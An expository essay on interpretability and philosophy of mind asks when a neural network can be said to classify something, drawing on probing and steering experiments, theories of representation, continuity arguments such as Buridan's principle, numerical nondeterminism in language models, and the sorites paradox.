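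To test steering, they shifted the activations in the first layer along the direction of that layer's probe. If a probe computes its score with weights w, the shift that changes the score by an amount c is

shift = c × w / ‖w‖²

where ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights. They chose c to correspond to a jump of one fifth of the task. Probes on the later layers registered no change. The model's movements did not come to match those the demonstration contained at the later point, in five demonstrations with five attempts each.

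Bhardwaj and colleagues conclude that progress is decodable but not steerable. Their experiment supports only the narrower conclusion that the model does not use this direction in this layer. The probe's reading in that layer had not depended on the instruction, so the shift may have missed whatever record of progress the model does use. The researchers could still use the probe to detect failures. If its reading lags behind the normal pace for a task, the robot is probably stuck, and an alarm based on this rule performed about as well as detectors trained on labelled failures.

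### Known and unknown names

In one case, the later layers of a language model do use the difference that researchers found. A model asked about a basketball player who does not exist may invent a birthplace or reply that it lacks the information. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for what determines which response Google's Gemma 2 models give.

They first asked the models for facts about players, films, cities and songs. An item counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got all of them wrong. They discarded the rest.

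They then read the activations at the last token of each name with a sparse autoencoder. This is a separate network that researchers train to rewrite a list of activations as a sum of a few directions, chosen from a much larger stock. Each direction has its own activation, which is zero for most inputs, and researchers often call these directions features. For every feature, Ferrando and colleagues calculated

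separation = share of known names that activate it − share of unknown names that activate it

A feature that was active for 90% of known names and 5% of unknown ones would score 0.85, the difference between the two rates. The researchers calculated this score separately for players, films, cities and songs, and picked the feature whose lowest score across the four was highest. They picked an "unknown" feature in the same way, but subtracted the rate for known names from the rate for unknown ones. They left out features that were active on more than 2% of random text.

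The resulting pair of features worked across all four types. "Michael Jordan", "12 Angry Men" and "Yellow Submarine" activated the known feature, while "Michael Joordan", "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine" activated the unknown one. In the smaller model, Gemma 2 2B, the features that best separated known from unknown names appeared from about layer 9. Titles of songs released after the models were trained also tended to activate the unknown feature more and the known feature less.

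So far this shows only that familiarity is decodable. To test use, Ferrando and colleagues added a multiple of a feature's direction d to the activations,

new activations = old activations + α × d

and put 100 questions about unknown items to the version of the model that Google had trained for conversation. When they added the unknown direction, Gemma 2 2B declined to answer almost every time, for all four types. It also declined to answer a question about a famous basketball player. Adding the known direction made refusals slightly rarer, and in one example the model supplied invented details about a made-up player, Wilson Brown, about whom it had previously declined to answer. For comparison, they repeated the experiment with ten randomly chosen features.

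These additions were about twice the usual size of the whole list of activations, and a push that large might produce effects that never occur in normal use. In a second experiment, which avoids this problem, the researchers altered the model's weights so that no part of it could write anything along the unknown direction. Refusals then became much rarer. The two experiments support each other well because one added the direction and the other removed it.

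They also traced part of the mechanism. Some attention heads, which are parts of the attention mechanism, move facts from a name to the place where the answer begins. These heads draw more on known names than on unknown ones. Adding the unknown direction made them draw less on names, even known ones, and adding the known direction made them draw more. The larger Gemma model and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B showed similar but weaker effects.

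Work on other models and languages provides similar evidence. *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b*, a forum post, reports that Anthropic found features for known names in Claude 3.5 Haiku that suppress the model's default refusal. The post's own experiments extended Ferrando and colleagues' work beyond English and found that steering still worked in Arabic, even though Gemma sometimes confidently places the Eiffel Tower in Dubai. A name can evidently count as known inside the model even when the model's information about it is false.

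These features are strong but limited evidence on whether the network recognises a person. Later layers respond to the difference between familiar and unfamiliar names, regardless of how people label it. But the same feature is active for Michael Jordan and for "Yellow Submarine", so the network cannot use it to tell Jordan from LeBron James. The category is closer to "something the model can recall facts about" than to any particular person. The experiments used written names, and a photograph of Jordan might not produce the same state.

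### Naming units by what they contribute

If use is what matters, it seems odd to name a unit after the inputs that activate it. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap describe an alternative for language models. When a unit in one of a transformer's MLPs is active, it adds something to the token's list of numbers:

contribution = the unit's activation × one fixed list of weights

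One can name the unit after what the fixed list does to the model's output, because only the activation varies with the input.

The unit in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that adds "John" in two unrelated contexts seems to mix categories only if we judge it by its inputs. In the first part of their work, Shone and Dunlap found that units contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of the sampled cases or fewer. A unit's contribution also kept roughly the same meaning when they moved it to most other layers. Many of the units that seem to mix categories may therefore mix them only in the inputs they respond to.

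The second part tested whether such descriptions are useful in practice. Units that Shone and Dunlap chose partly by their contributions steered models about as well as methods that need training. Units usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, but better than a keyword search.

A unit can contribute something that the network doesn't use, because what the unit adds can have no effect on later layers. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many units before a model got a fact wrong, even though those units generally stood for concepts related to that fact. The model's answer may therefore not depend on a given unit's contribution, even when that contribution is clear.

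Names based on contributions may also fail to match any category of input. "Adds 'John'" describes what the unit does, but people have no ordinary word for the inputs that activate it. In the scene network, the first unit contributes 6h1 to the sum that σ converts into the output, and the second contributes nothing. This method would therefore name the first unit "raises the chance of review" and leave the second unnamed, so neither would be labelled "war zone".

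### Information versus use

In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2025) connects probing and changing activations to two kinds of theory about what makes an internal state represent something. Probing relies on information theories, which explain representation by what causes the state, while changing activations to see what happens relies on use theories, which explain it by the state's effects.

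Chalmers illustrates the second approach with an experiment by Meng and colleagues on GPT-J, a language model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". They scrambled the activations for the tower's name so that the model no longer answered "Paris", then restored the original activations in one place at a time. Restoring activations in a middle layer did the most to bring back "Paris", apart from restoring those just before the output. The researchers then altered that layer so that the model completed the sentence with "Rome". The altered model also produced advice to fly to Rome to see the tower.

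The edit had some, but not all, of the effects we would expect if the model believed that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome. For example, the altered model did not complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower".

Combining the two approaches gives better evidence. Researchers trained a network on the moves of Othello games and found that they could use a probe to read from its activations whether a square held a black or a white piece. When they changed the activations so that the probe's output for a square switched from black to white, the network's moves suited a board with a white piece there. The probe identified what the activations were about, and the moves showed that the network used them accordingly.

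Chalmers reports a widespread view that neither information nor use is enough by itself. Information works fairly well for perception but less well for abstract concepts such as democracy. Use works better for abstract concepts but often leaves several interpretations open. So a photograph of a known person should be an easier case than a text about a political dispute, because political disputes share no visible property and much depends on what the reader infers.

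He also distinguishes concepts from propositions. If the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active in a system, it may be representing an instruction to kill humans or an instruction not to. A state that stands for the concept "war zone" may likewise be active because a picture shows one, because a picture is captioned "not a war zone", or because the text is about a film. Finding the concept, even with evidence that later layers use it, therefore does not show that the network has judged this street to be a war zone.

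### War zones and film sets

A judgment can be wrong, so an account of classification should explain what an error would be. Suppose the scene network flags a picture of a film set built to look like a shelled street. If the region stands for "war zone", the network has made a mistake. But such sets and real shelled streets both produce activations in the region, so an observer could equally well say that it stands for "war zone or film set", in which case the network has classified the picture correctly.

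Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, after the "or". Baker and colleagues illustrate it with the faces that people see in electric sockets. If a brain area responded in the same way to faces and sockets, one could say that it correctly represents "a face or a socket". One can redescribe any apparent error like this by adding its cause to the description, so if a state represents whatever causes it, it can never misrepresent anything.

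Fred Dretske's first answer, from 1981, distinguished a learning period from what comes afterwards. Adults correct a child who is learning the word "robin" until the child uses it only for robins. That period settles what the child's inner state is about, so if another bird activates the state years later, the child has made a mistake. Dretske later put the point in terms of function. An inner state acquires the function of indicating robins if learning gave it control over behaviour because it indicated robins. Like anything with a function, the state can then fail to perform its function.

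This suits neural networks in one respect, because their training usually has a definite end. If the scene network's training pictures included real war zones but no film sets, its response to the first film set comes after the learning period and can count as an error. Jerry Fodor objected that a look-alike would also have activated the state during learning if one had appeared, so it is unclear why its absence should matter.

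In the tank story, the tanks and the morning light always appeared together in the first batch of photographs, so the network's state carried information about both. The learning period alone cannot determine whether the network was later wrong about tanks or right about the light.

Ruth Millikan defines a state's content in terms of its consumer, which is whatever uses the state. On her view, the content is the condition that had to hold for the consumer's response to do the job that evolution or learning selected it to do. A frog snaps at small dark moving things, but snapping has helped frogs survive only when the thing was food. The frog's state is therefore about food, and a frog that snaps at a pellet has made a mistake. Others hold that the state is about small moving things, so the frog was right about the pellet. Baker and colleagues note that this debate continues.

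On Millikan's account, the tank network is mistaken, because during training the answer "tank" reduced its error because a tank was there, and the light mattered only as a sign of one. The account's answer about the scene network is less welcome. The later part of that network produces a probability of review, so the relevant condition is whatever made a picture worth reviewing in the training examples. If editors had flagged every picture whose origin was in doubt, the film set was a correct detection. The war-zone observer would still record a false alarm, but only relative to a category the network never had the function of tracking.

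These answers rely on history, which nobody can read from the weights. Two copies of the scene network could have identical weights and outputs, yet their response to a film set might be an error for one and not the other because different editors chose their training examples. For artificial networks, that history also includes people's decisions about what to reward. Millikan's account therefore still depends on people, but it gives the deciding role to those who trained the network rather than those who later labelled its activations.

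A network's output can be wrong even when an earlier state was right. Baker and colleagues mention people who put on prism glasses and at first reach to the wrong side of an object. Their visual system still contains information about the object's position, but they use it poorly when they reach. The face experiment with Qwen3-VL 8B may be similar. The model's activations matched known faces better than its answers did, so in some cases the later layers probably failed to use a difference present in the activations.

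### Degrees of use and rival descriptions

One objection to the proposal that classifying depends on use is that use comes in degrees. Suppose an engineer changes the scene network's output to σ(6h1 + 0.1h2 − 3). Setting h2 to zero for the shelled street now lowers the probability of review only from 0.78 to 0.77, so the network uses h2, but very little. Any minimum effect required to count as use is another threshold that somebody has chosen.

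A more serious problem is that the same effect may fit several categories. Picture C, the beach, has a probability of review of 0.14. When the experimenter moves its activations by a distance of 0.5 in the direction that raises the war-zone score fastest, the probability rises to 0.71. Moving them equally far in the direction that raises the rubble score fastest gives 0.76. Each observer could claim that their category steers the network, but both directions raise the probability only because they increase h1. The test does rule out some categories, such as "soldiers", whose direction changes only h2 and has no effect.

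An experimenter can do better by moving the activations so that a score stays constant but the output changes. Moving the shelled street's activations from (0.7, 0.8) to (0.5, 1.2) leaves its war-zone score at exactly 1.4, but the probability of review falls from 0.77 to 0.50. Moving them to (0.6, 0.3) instead leaves its rubble score at 1.2, and the probability falls to 0.65. The network therefore responds to something other than either score. Such experiments are harder in a large model, partly because smoke, rubble and soldiers tend to occur together, and partly because there are always categories nobody has thought to test.

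Hu and colleagues distinguish between showing that a component matters and showing what it does. When experimenters suddenly silence one brain area in zebra finches, the birds' song breaks down at once, but it recovers after permanent damage to the same area. The sudden silencing had disrupted other areas that could still produce the song. The opposite problem can occur in language models, where later parts sometimes compensate when researchers remove an attention head. The size of an effect may therefore overstate or understate a component's role. A better test is to predict which later quantities should change, in which direction, and which should stay the same.

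The observer also decides which effects count. Adding the unknown direction to Gemma's activations made it refuse almost every question about unknown items. When Ferrando and colleagues asked the model whether it was sure it knew an item, the known and unknown directions shifted its preference between "yes" and "no", but pushing unknown items towards "known" had only a slight effect. Whether the model "uses" its sense of familiarity therefore depends partly on whether one looks at its refusals or its reports about itself. What a state represents can also depend on where one draws the boundary of the system. Baker and colleagues give the example of a baby's distress, which leads to crying. For the baby alone the state may represent discomfort, while in the larger system of baby and parent it represents a need for help.

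These choices leave less freedom than the choice of a label. An observer can call any region a war zone, but cannot make the scene network's output depend on h2 by measuring the output differently. Much of the remaining disagreement also disappears if people say which effect they mean. Experiments have tested and supported the claim that this difference affects whether Gemma answers, and someone who cares only about the model's reports on itself has no reason to deny it.

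## Why a continuous network need not have a point where classifying begins

Most of the arithmetic inside a network is continuous, and nothing in continuous arithmetic requires an exact point at which the network starts to classify. People tend to expect such a point even if use comes in degrees, and some networks may have one.

### Why a continuous function cannot jump between answers

A function is continuous if its output changes as little as one likes, provided the change in its input is small enough. Suppose a function has only two possible outputs, 0 for "not a war zone" and 1 for "war zone". Suppose also that its inputs form a connected set, which here means that an unbroken path leads from any input to any other without leaving the set. If the function is continuous, it must give the same answer for every input. The proof goes as follows:

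1. Suppose the function gives 0 at the start of some path and 1 at the end.
2. The midpoint of the path gives either 0 or 1, so one half of the path still has different answers at its two ends. Keep that half.
3. Repeat this. After ten halvings, less than a thousandth of the path is left, and its ends still have different answers.
4. The remaining pieces close in on a single point. Whatever the answer at that point, some points as close to it as one likes have the other answer.
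5. Continuity requires every point close enough to have an answer less than one half away from the answer there. Since 0 and 1 are a whole unit apart, all these answers must be the same. This contradicts step 4, so the function cannot give both answers.

The same proof works for any finite list of answers. A continuous network therefore can't divide a connected set of pictures into "yes" and "no" with nothing between them. For example, the scene network's probability of review must take every value between 0.14 and 0.77 along any continuous path from the beach to the shelled street.

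### ReLU units bend the function without breaking it

A ReLU unit may look like an exception, because it is off below a certain point and on above it. But its output is zero at that point whichever side one comes from, so only the slope changes. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) gives a general formula in which each ReLU adds one bend to a line. For a line whose slope changes from 1 to 3 at x = 1, the formula amounts to

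f(x) = x + 2 × max(0, x − 1)

This gives 0.99 at x = 0.99 and 1.03 at x = 1.01. The function rises faster after the bend but doesn't jump. *Shallower ReLU Network Representations via Exact Linear Algebra* (2026) explains that every network made only of weighted sums and ReLUs computes a continuous function with linear pieces, and that such networks can reproduce every function of that kind exactly.

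A bend has an exact location but, like the edges of polytopes, it usually makes a poor category boundary. If a unit computed max(0, s) from the war-zone score s, its activation just past the bend at s = 0 might be 0.001, which would normally make almost no difference to later layers.

### From the beach to the shelled street

In the scene network's activation space, let t rise from 0 to 1 along the straight line from the beach at (0.2, 0.1) to the shelled street at (0.7, 0.8), so that

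h1 = 0.2 + 0.5t and h2 = 0.1 + 0.7t

With these values, the war-zone score 4h1 + 2h2 − 3 and the probability of review σ(6h1 − 3) become

s = −2 + 3.4t and p = σ(−1.8 + 3t)

If the war-zone observer reads σ(s) as a probability, a threshold of 0.5 is reached at s = 0, when t = 2/3.4 = 0.59. A threshold of 0.7 is reached at s = 0.85, when t = 0.84. The table also includes the rubble observer's line and the agency's rule about one half.

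| What happens | t | Activations |
|---|---|---|
| The rubble score reaches 0 | 0.33 | (0.37, 0.33) |
| The war-zone probability reaches 0.5 | 0.59 | (0.49, 0.51) |
| The probability of review reaches 0.5 | 0.60 | (0.50, 0.52) |
| The war-zone probability reaches 0.7 | 0.84 | (0.62, 0.69) |

Each step of 0.01 in t moves the hidden layer's activations by about 0.009, with no jump at any of these points. Between t = 0.59 and t = 0.61, the probability of review rises only from 0.49 to 0.51, but the agency's system switches from ignoring the picture to sending it to a reviewer. The meaning of the word "classify" could still fix an exact point where classifying begins, as some philosophical theories of vagueness hold, but no sudden change in this network does.

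The lines at 0.59 and 0.60 happen to be close on this path, but that doesn't show that the observer has found the system's own boundary. On another path, where h2 stays at 0.8 while h1 rises, the observer's line falls at h1 = 0.35 and the agency's at h1 = 0.5.

### Between apples and bananas

Marro, Evangelista and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Implicitly Continuous*, followed similar paths through real language models. They mixed the embeddings of "apples" and "bananas" (the lists of numbers that represent these words before the first layer) in varying proportions and asked Llama 3 8B whether the result was red. As the share of "bananas" increased, the model's output moved smoothly from "yes" to "no".

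The states in between were not always simple mixtures. When asked for the most common colour of the blended fruit, Llama 3 and some other models gave "green" in the middle of the path. An observer with only the labels "apple" and "banana" would have to assign these states to one or the other, although "green" fits neither red apples nor yellow bananas.

In another experiment, the sentence contained the word "apple" four times, and the researchers gradually reduced the weight that the attention mechanism gave each "apple". When asked how many fruits the sentence mentioned, Llama 3 gave each answer from 1 to 4 at some setting, and it shifted gradually from one answer to the next.

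Texts, however, are separate points with no continuous path between them. Nobody can type a word halfway between "apples" and "bananas", for example. A model could therefore in principle treat every article people write as either clearly about a political dispute or clearly not. The proof rules out a jump in the model's continuous arithmetic, but it does not guarantee that any real article falls between the two.

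### Buridan's donkey

In *Buridan's Principle* (1984), the computer scientist Leslie Lamport argued that no device can take a continuous input and guarantee a definite answer by a fixed deadline. He named the result after the medieval philosopher Jean Buridan, who is associated with the story of a donkey that starves between two equal bales of hay.

A donkey starts somewhere between two bales, one at position 0 and the other at position 1. Its position an hour later depends continuously on where it started. A donkey that starts at a bale stays there, so some starting positions must leave the donkey between the bales after an hour. The same is true after a week, which is long enough for the donkey to starve. These starting positions need not be in the middle, and there may be very few of them.

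The donkey would face the same problem if it followed the common suggestion to go right whenever it cannot decide, because it would have to decide whether it was undecided. Random disturbances, another suggested solution, cannot rule out accidental starvation, because a disturbance is as likely to push a donkey into an unlucky position as out of one. Lamport accepts that such disturbances can prevent anyone from starving the donkey on purpose.

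Lamport thinks the principle probably applies to perception too, since recognising a chair, a table or a dog means choosing one of a fixed set of possibilities based on a continuous pattern of light. A device can avoid the problem if it has unlimited time or if its output doesn't have to be discrete. The scene network finishes after a fixed number of steps, but its output is continuous and is 0.5 for some pictures.

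### The proof by Lamport and Palais

*On the Glitch Phenomenon* (Lamport and Palais 2017, first circulated in 1976) gives the mathematics for a more general case. Its example is an arbiter, a circuit that determines which of two signals arrived first. It should send a positive pulse if the first wire's signal came earlier and a negative pulse if the second wire's did. If the signals arrive almost together, either pulse is acceptable, but the circuit must send one.

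The proof treats the circuit as a function from the whole course of its input over time to the whole course of its output. It needs three facts:

1. The function is continuous, so a small enough change in the input changes the output as little as one likes up to any given time.
2. An unbroken path connects any two possible inputs. In the example, one can gradually shift the arrival times.
3. No unbroken path connects a positive pulse to a negative one through outputs in which the decision comes before a fixed deadline.

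The first two facts imply that an unbroken path of actual outputs connects the positive pulse to the negative one. Given the third, some outputs on that path must miss the deadline. Along one such path, the positive pulse comes later and later until, in the middle, no pulse comes and the circuit never decides. After that, a negative pulse comes, extremely late at first and then earlier and earlier.

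Lamport and Palais argue that the output of a flip-flop, the circuit that stores a single 0 or 1, varies continuously with its starting state up to any finite time, even though its final state may jump from one value to the other. This continuity is the hardest part of their argument to establish. It follows from natural assumptions if ordinary differential equations describe the device, but they knew of no equally general result for partial differential equations, which physicists use for quantities spread through space. They also leave open whether a real device would ever take unlimited time to settle, because an approximate theory can show only that it will occasionally take much longer than usual.

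### Circuits that hesitate

Engineers have observed this hesitation, which they call metastability. A computer has to check whether a device such as a keyboard has sent it a signal. If 0 volts means "no" and 5 volts means "yes", a check at the wrong moment may find the signal at 2.5 volts. According to Lamport, some circuits may then read it as 0 and others as 1. For years many engineers did not believe their binary circuits could produce a "half", and he thinks some computers probably failed once or twice a week as a result.

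Ginosar (2011), in *Metastability and Synchronizers*, notes that anyone can make a flip-flop metastable by changing its input at the instant it takes a reading. *Synchronization and Arbitration in Digital Systems* explains that an arbiter's decision time can grow without limit as the gap between two signals approaches zero.

The usual remedy is to wait. In a well-designed circuit, the chance that the output has not settled to 0 or 1 falls exponentially with time, so a short delay can make this failure less likely than other faults. Computers behave digitally because engineers design them so that they normally read a stored bit only when its voltage is clearly in the range for 0 or the range for 1.

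### How long a decision takes

A simple equation shows why some decisions take so much longer than others. Let x be the state of a device that should end at +1 for "war zone" or −1 for "not a war zone", and let it change at the rate

dx/dt = x − x³

If x is between 0 and 1 it rises towards 1, and if it is between −1 and 0 it falls towards −1. At exactly 0 the rate is zero, so the state stays there. Solving the equation gives the time that x needs to get from a positive starting value x₀ to 0.9:

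time = ln(0.9/√(1 − 0.9²)) − ln(x₀/√(1 − x₀²))

| Starting value | Time to reach 0.9 |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.0 |
| 0.001 | 7.6 |
| 0.000001 | 14.5 |

Starting a thousand times closer to zero adds only about 6.9 time units to the delay, but the delay has no upper limit. Long delays are still rare. If the starting values are spread evenly between −1 and 1, only about one in 11,000 is still between −0.9 and 0.9 after 10 time units.

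After 7.6 time units, a device started at 0.001 has reached about 0.9, and one started at −0.001 has reached about −0.9. One started at 0.0001 has reached only 0.2. Running the device for longer makes the transition between the two answers steeper, but it doesn't become a jump in any finite time.

### Where real systems force a choice

Many AI systems contain discontinuous steps. In a language model, argmax selects the single highest-scoring token, however small its lead, and that token becomes part of the input for the next step.

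A small numerical error may be enough to change a network's answer. A computer rounds its results, so the order in which it adds numbers can matter. With rounding to two digits, 10 + 0.4 + 0.4 gives 10 when added from the left, since each 10.4 becomes 10, but 11 when the two small numbers are added first. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that a model may do the arithmetic for the same prompt in a different order depending on which other requests are in its batch. The resulting differences are tiny, but they can change which token scores highest when two scores are nearly equal.

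Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, ran models on the same prompts in two number formats, always choosing the highest-scoring token. Depending on the model and the test, the outputs differed for 49% to 100% of the prompts. For TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion weights, they differed on 59 of 100 mathematics problems. In those 59 cases, the gap between the scores of the two best tokens at the relevant step was typically about 0.00001, and in 30 of them it was exactly zero. In comparable cases where the outputs didn't differ, the gap was typically about 5.9.

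The errors that had built up through the model's 22 layers were not noticeably larger at steps where the token changed than at steps where it stayed the same. A changed token could still have large effects, since it often led to a different continuation. For another model, the final answers to 19% of the mathematics problems changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

Token sampling also produces a discrete token, but picks it at random. If "yes" has a probability of 0.51 and "no" has 0.49, the program might draw a random number between 0 and 1 and output "yes" if it is below 0.51. Two runs can then give opposite answers from identical activations. Some systems first discard all but the k most probable tokens, which adds another cutoff. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) points out that tiny numerical differences can change which tokens pass this cutoff and which sequence the program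 samples.

Routing makes a discrete choice inside the network. Some models replace a single MLP with many small subnetworks, called experts. A router gives each expert a score, and only the k highest-scoring experts process the token. Suppose k is 1 and two experts would return 3 and 8. If a tiny change in the input moves their scores from 2.01 and 2.00 to 2.00 and 2.01, the result jumps from 3 to 8.

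Tran Huu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) proved in *Geometric and Stochastic Analysis of Discontinuities in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* that a sparse mixture-of-experts layer changes smoothly while the selected experts stay the same, and can jump only where experts' scores tie at the cutoff for selection. These ties take up no volume in the space of inputs, just as a line takes up no area on a page, but an input that drifts at random will still cross one eventually.

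A router could therefore give a network an exact internal boundary that no observer drew. For that to be the boundary of "war zone", the router would have to send pictures of war zones to different experts from other pictures, and showing this would need separate evidence. These models can also work well without the jump. Tran Huu and colleagues let experts just below the cutoff contribute a little, and more the closer they were to it. This removed the jump, and language models trained this way predicted text slightly better than those with the usual router.

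Software around the network often adds thresholds, as the agency's rule does. Du and colleagues used one to reduce the disagreements they had found. If the gap between the two best tokens was below 0.001, their program recalculated the final scores more precisely. The program did this at about 1% of steps, which raised the share of prompts with identical outputs by 22 to 36 percentage points on one type of chip. The threshold makes the decision to recalculate discrete, but the researchers chose it and the model did not learn it.

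### Computers use finitely many numbers

A critic may object that no digital network is really continuous, because computers store numbers with limited precision. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compares three common formats, BF16, FP16 and FP32, which store 7, 10 and 23 binary digits of a number's fractional part. BF16 has only 128 values from 0.5 up to 1, about 0.004 apart, while FP32 has more than eight million in the same range.

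The objection is correct about the proof. On a computer, the path from the beach to the street is a series of separate points, and any function defined only on separate points is continuous. There is also a last point where the war-zone score is below zero.

But these small jumps occur all along the path, and none stands out as the start of classifying. Finite precision makes an abrupt change possible, but the change need not be important. Every other threshold also has a last point below it, so having one doesn't show that a threshold is where classifying begins. Changing from BF16 to FP32 would move the jumps and make them much smaller, but nobody would say that this changed the network's concept of a war zone.

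### Steep transitions

A steep transition may be as good as a jump for practical purposes. In the scene network, h1 must rise by 0.73 for the probability of review to go from 0.1 to 0.9. If an engineer multiplied the weight and the constant in the output formula by 100, a rise of 0.0073 would be enough. Almost every picture would then get a probability close to 0 or 1.

The steeper the network's output, the less the choice of threshold matters. On the path from the beach to the street, the original network's output reaches 0.5 at t = 0.60 and 0.7 at t = 0.88. In the steeper network, the two points are only 0.003 apart. People with different thresholds would disagree about very few pictures, and it would be reasonable to say the network itself has a boundary there.

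That boundary would still be a narrow band rather than a point. We have to measure a real network to find out whether it has such a band, and using a steeper probe cannot create one.

### Commitment in the brain

Recognition in brains may seem to end in an abrupt decision. In *Transitions in dynamical regime and neural mode during perceptual decisions*, Luo, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained rats to listen to clicks from the left and right, then turn to the side with more clicks to get water. The researchers recorded from hundreds of neurons at once in 12 rats.

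At first, the clicks mostly drove the neurons' activity. Later, the activity developed largely by itself and in a different direction. Luo and colleagues suspected that this change marked the moment the rat decided, so they built a simplified model to estimate that moment in each trial. They found one in 34.7% of trials. Its timing varied widely, and it sometimes came a second or more before the rat moved.

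If a rat had committed to a choice, further clicks should not have affected it. The researchers tested this on 9,397 of 55,057 trials, in which the estimated moment of commitment was at least 0.2 seconds from both the start and the end of the clicks. Clicks before that moment influenced the choice, but the influence of clicks dropped abruptly to zero afterwards. Rats were also less accurate in trials without a detectable moment of commitment.

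This is good evidence that a brain can commit quickly and before it has to act. But the task offered only two answers, and the exact instant comes from the simplified model, in which the neurons switch all at once. The more detailed model behind it describes a rapid change within a continuous flow, much as x in the equation above moves slowly near 0 and then faster towards +1 or −1. The method found no moment of commitment in about two thirds of trials, either because there was none or because the recordings did not reveal it.

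The scene network processes a photograph in a single pass, so it receives no later evidence that it could ignore. A language model reading a long article receives evidence over time, as the rats did. Researchers could vary the later paragraphs and check whether they still affect the activations that distinguish a political dispute from other topics. If the paragraphs suddenly stopped affecting those activations partway through the article, that would be evidence of a commitment inside the model.

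## Borderline cases and forced answers

Philosophers disagree about whether vague words have exact boundaries when the things they describe change gradually. "War zone" and "classified" are vague for different reasons.

Vagueness also differs from ambiguity. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) explains that an ambiguous word has several meanings, while a vague word can have a single meaning with an unclear boundary. "Tall" has one meaning, but people don't become tall at any particular height. "Classified" is both ambiguous and vague. It may refer to a network's output, a labelled region, the way later layers use a state, or a judgment. The first two senses become precise once someone fixes the list of outputs, or the probe and its threshold. The other two stay vague. For example, later layers can treat a region more or less uniformly, and nobody has decided how uniform the treatment must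 be to count as classification.

### From a peaceful street to a battlefield

Suppose an artist makes 1,001 pictures of one street, numbered from 0 to 1,000. Picture 0 shows a peaceful street and picture 1,000 shows a battlefield. Each picture has slightly more damage and smoke than the one before, but nobody can see the difference between neighbours. One can then argue as follows:

1. Picture 0 does not show a war zone.
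2. If a picture does not show a war zone, neither does the next one.
3. Therefore picture 1,000 does not show a war zone.

This is a sorites paradox, from the Greek word for a heap. The original version starts from the premises that one grain of wheat is not a heap and that adding one grain never makes a heap. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997) reports that historians usually credit it to Eubulides, a philosopher of the fourth century BC. The second premise is so plausible because a vague word seems to go on applying across very small differences, a property Crispin Wright named "tolerance". The argument also works backwards, starting from the battlefield and concluding that the peaceful street is a war zone.

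A sorites paradox about "classified" needs a different series of cases. We could save a copy of a network after each small adjustment during its training and give every copy the same clear photograph of a battle. The first copy has random weights and has not classified the photograph as a war zone. It seems that one small adjustment cannot make the difference, which would mean that the fully trained network has not classified it either. The photograph clearly shows a war zone in every case, so the vagueness of "war zone" cannot be the cause of this paradox.

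Conversely, if a system has to print one label and prints "war zone" for picture 500, it has clearly classified the picture in the sense of giving an output, even if the picture is a borderline case.

### The forced march

In a version that Terence Horgan named the "forced march", someone goes through the series and has to answer yes or no at every step. People who never switch end up saying that a battlefield is not a war zone, so competent speakers must switch somewhere. In *Forced-march Sorites arguments and linguistic competence*, Åkerman (2013) writes that one would expect different people to switch at different points, and the same person to switch at different points on different runs, but nobody to switch among the clear cases. Åkerman adds that the few experiments seem to confirm this.

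Some philosophers conclude that the boundary of a vague word exists only relative to a person at a time, and that the switch marks it. Åkerman objects that this assumes what it is meant to prove. How people use a word is distinct from the set of things the word is true of. If two people disagree about picture 500, we cannot tell from the forced march alone whether the word has a different boundary for each of them or one of them is wrong.

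Diana Raffman suggested in 1994 that switching answers also changes how the speaker is inclined to judge nearby cases. Someone who has just called picture 501 a war zone is now inclined to say the same of picture 500, although she denied it a moment ago. She never treats the two neighbours differently at the same moment, so she can get from "no" to "yes" without drawing a line between them.

A network with fixed weights does not change in this way. Suppose the news agency had trained the made-up scene network on pictures labelled "war zone" or "not a war zone", so that its output p is now the probability of a war zone. Suppose also that the activations for the street move evenly from (0.2, 0.1) to (0.7, 0.8). For picture n, the output is then

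p = σ(−1.8 + 0.003n)

If the agency adds a rule that the system must answer "yes" when p is at least 0.5, the system switches at picture 600 on every run and in both directions. With a threshold of 0.7, it would switch just as consistently at picture 883. The rule therefore creates the line in this network, and the consistent switching does not show that there was already a line at picture 600.

If a switch stayed in the same place when experimenters changed how they forced the answer, that would be evidence that the line already existed. In a test of this kind on ResNet-18, most of the colour borders stayed in place when the researchers moved the training examples. A language model may behave more like Raffman's speaker if its earlier answers remain in its prompt, because they can influence the next one.

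### Theories of vagueness

Picture 700 has a p of 0.57. If the agency has no rule about thresholds, has the network classified this picture as a war zone? The main theories of vagueness imply different answers.

Timothy Williamson holds that vague words have sharp boundaries that we cannot know. If he is right, one picture is the first that the network has classified as a war zone, and picture 700 falls on one side of that boundary or the other. The boundary depends on how people use the term "war zone", but in a way too complicated for anyone to work out. We also can't recognise the boundary when we reach it, because knowledge needs a margin for error. We know that a word applies to something only if it also applies to things that are barely different. This condition fails right beside a boundary, so a correct answer there would be luck.

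Kit Fine proposed in 1975 that a statement containing a vague word is true if it is true on every acceptable way of making the word precise. Suppose the acceptable thresholds for "classified as a war zone" run from 0.5 to 0.7. The statement that the network has classified the picture is then false up to picture 599, true from picture 883, and neither for the pictures in between, such as picture 700. Every threshold makes some picture the first to be classified, so it is true that there is a first one. But no picture is first on every threshold, so it is not true of any particular picture that it is the first. Critics find it odd that "there is a first picture" can be true when "this is the first picture" is true of none. The proposal also seems to draw two new sharp lines, after picture 599 and before picture 883, a problem philosophers call higher-order vagueness.

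Others hold that truth comes in degrees from 0 to 1. If p is the degree to which the network has classified a picture, the truth of "it has not classified this picture" falls from 0.86 at picture 0 to 0.23 at picture 1,000. In a standard logic for such degrees, "if A, then B" falls short of 1 only by as much as B is less true than A. No step in the series loses more than 0.00075, so every "if" statement is at least 0.999 true, but the losses add up to 0.63 over the thousand steps. This explains well why each step of the paradox seems fine.

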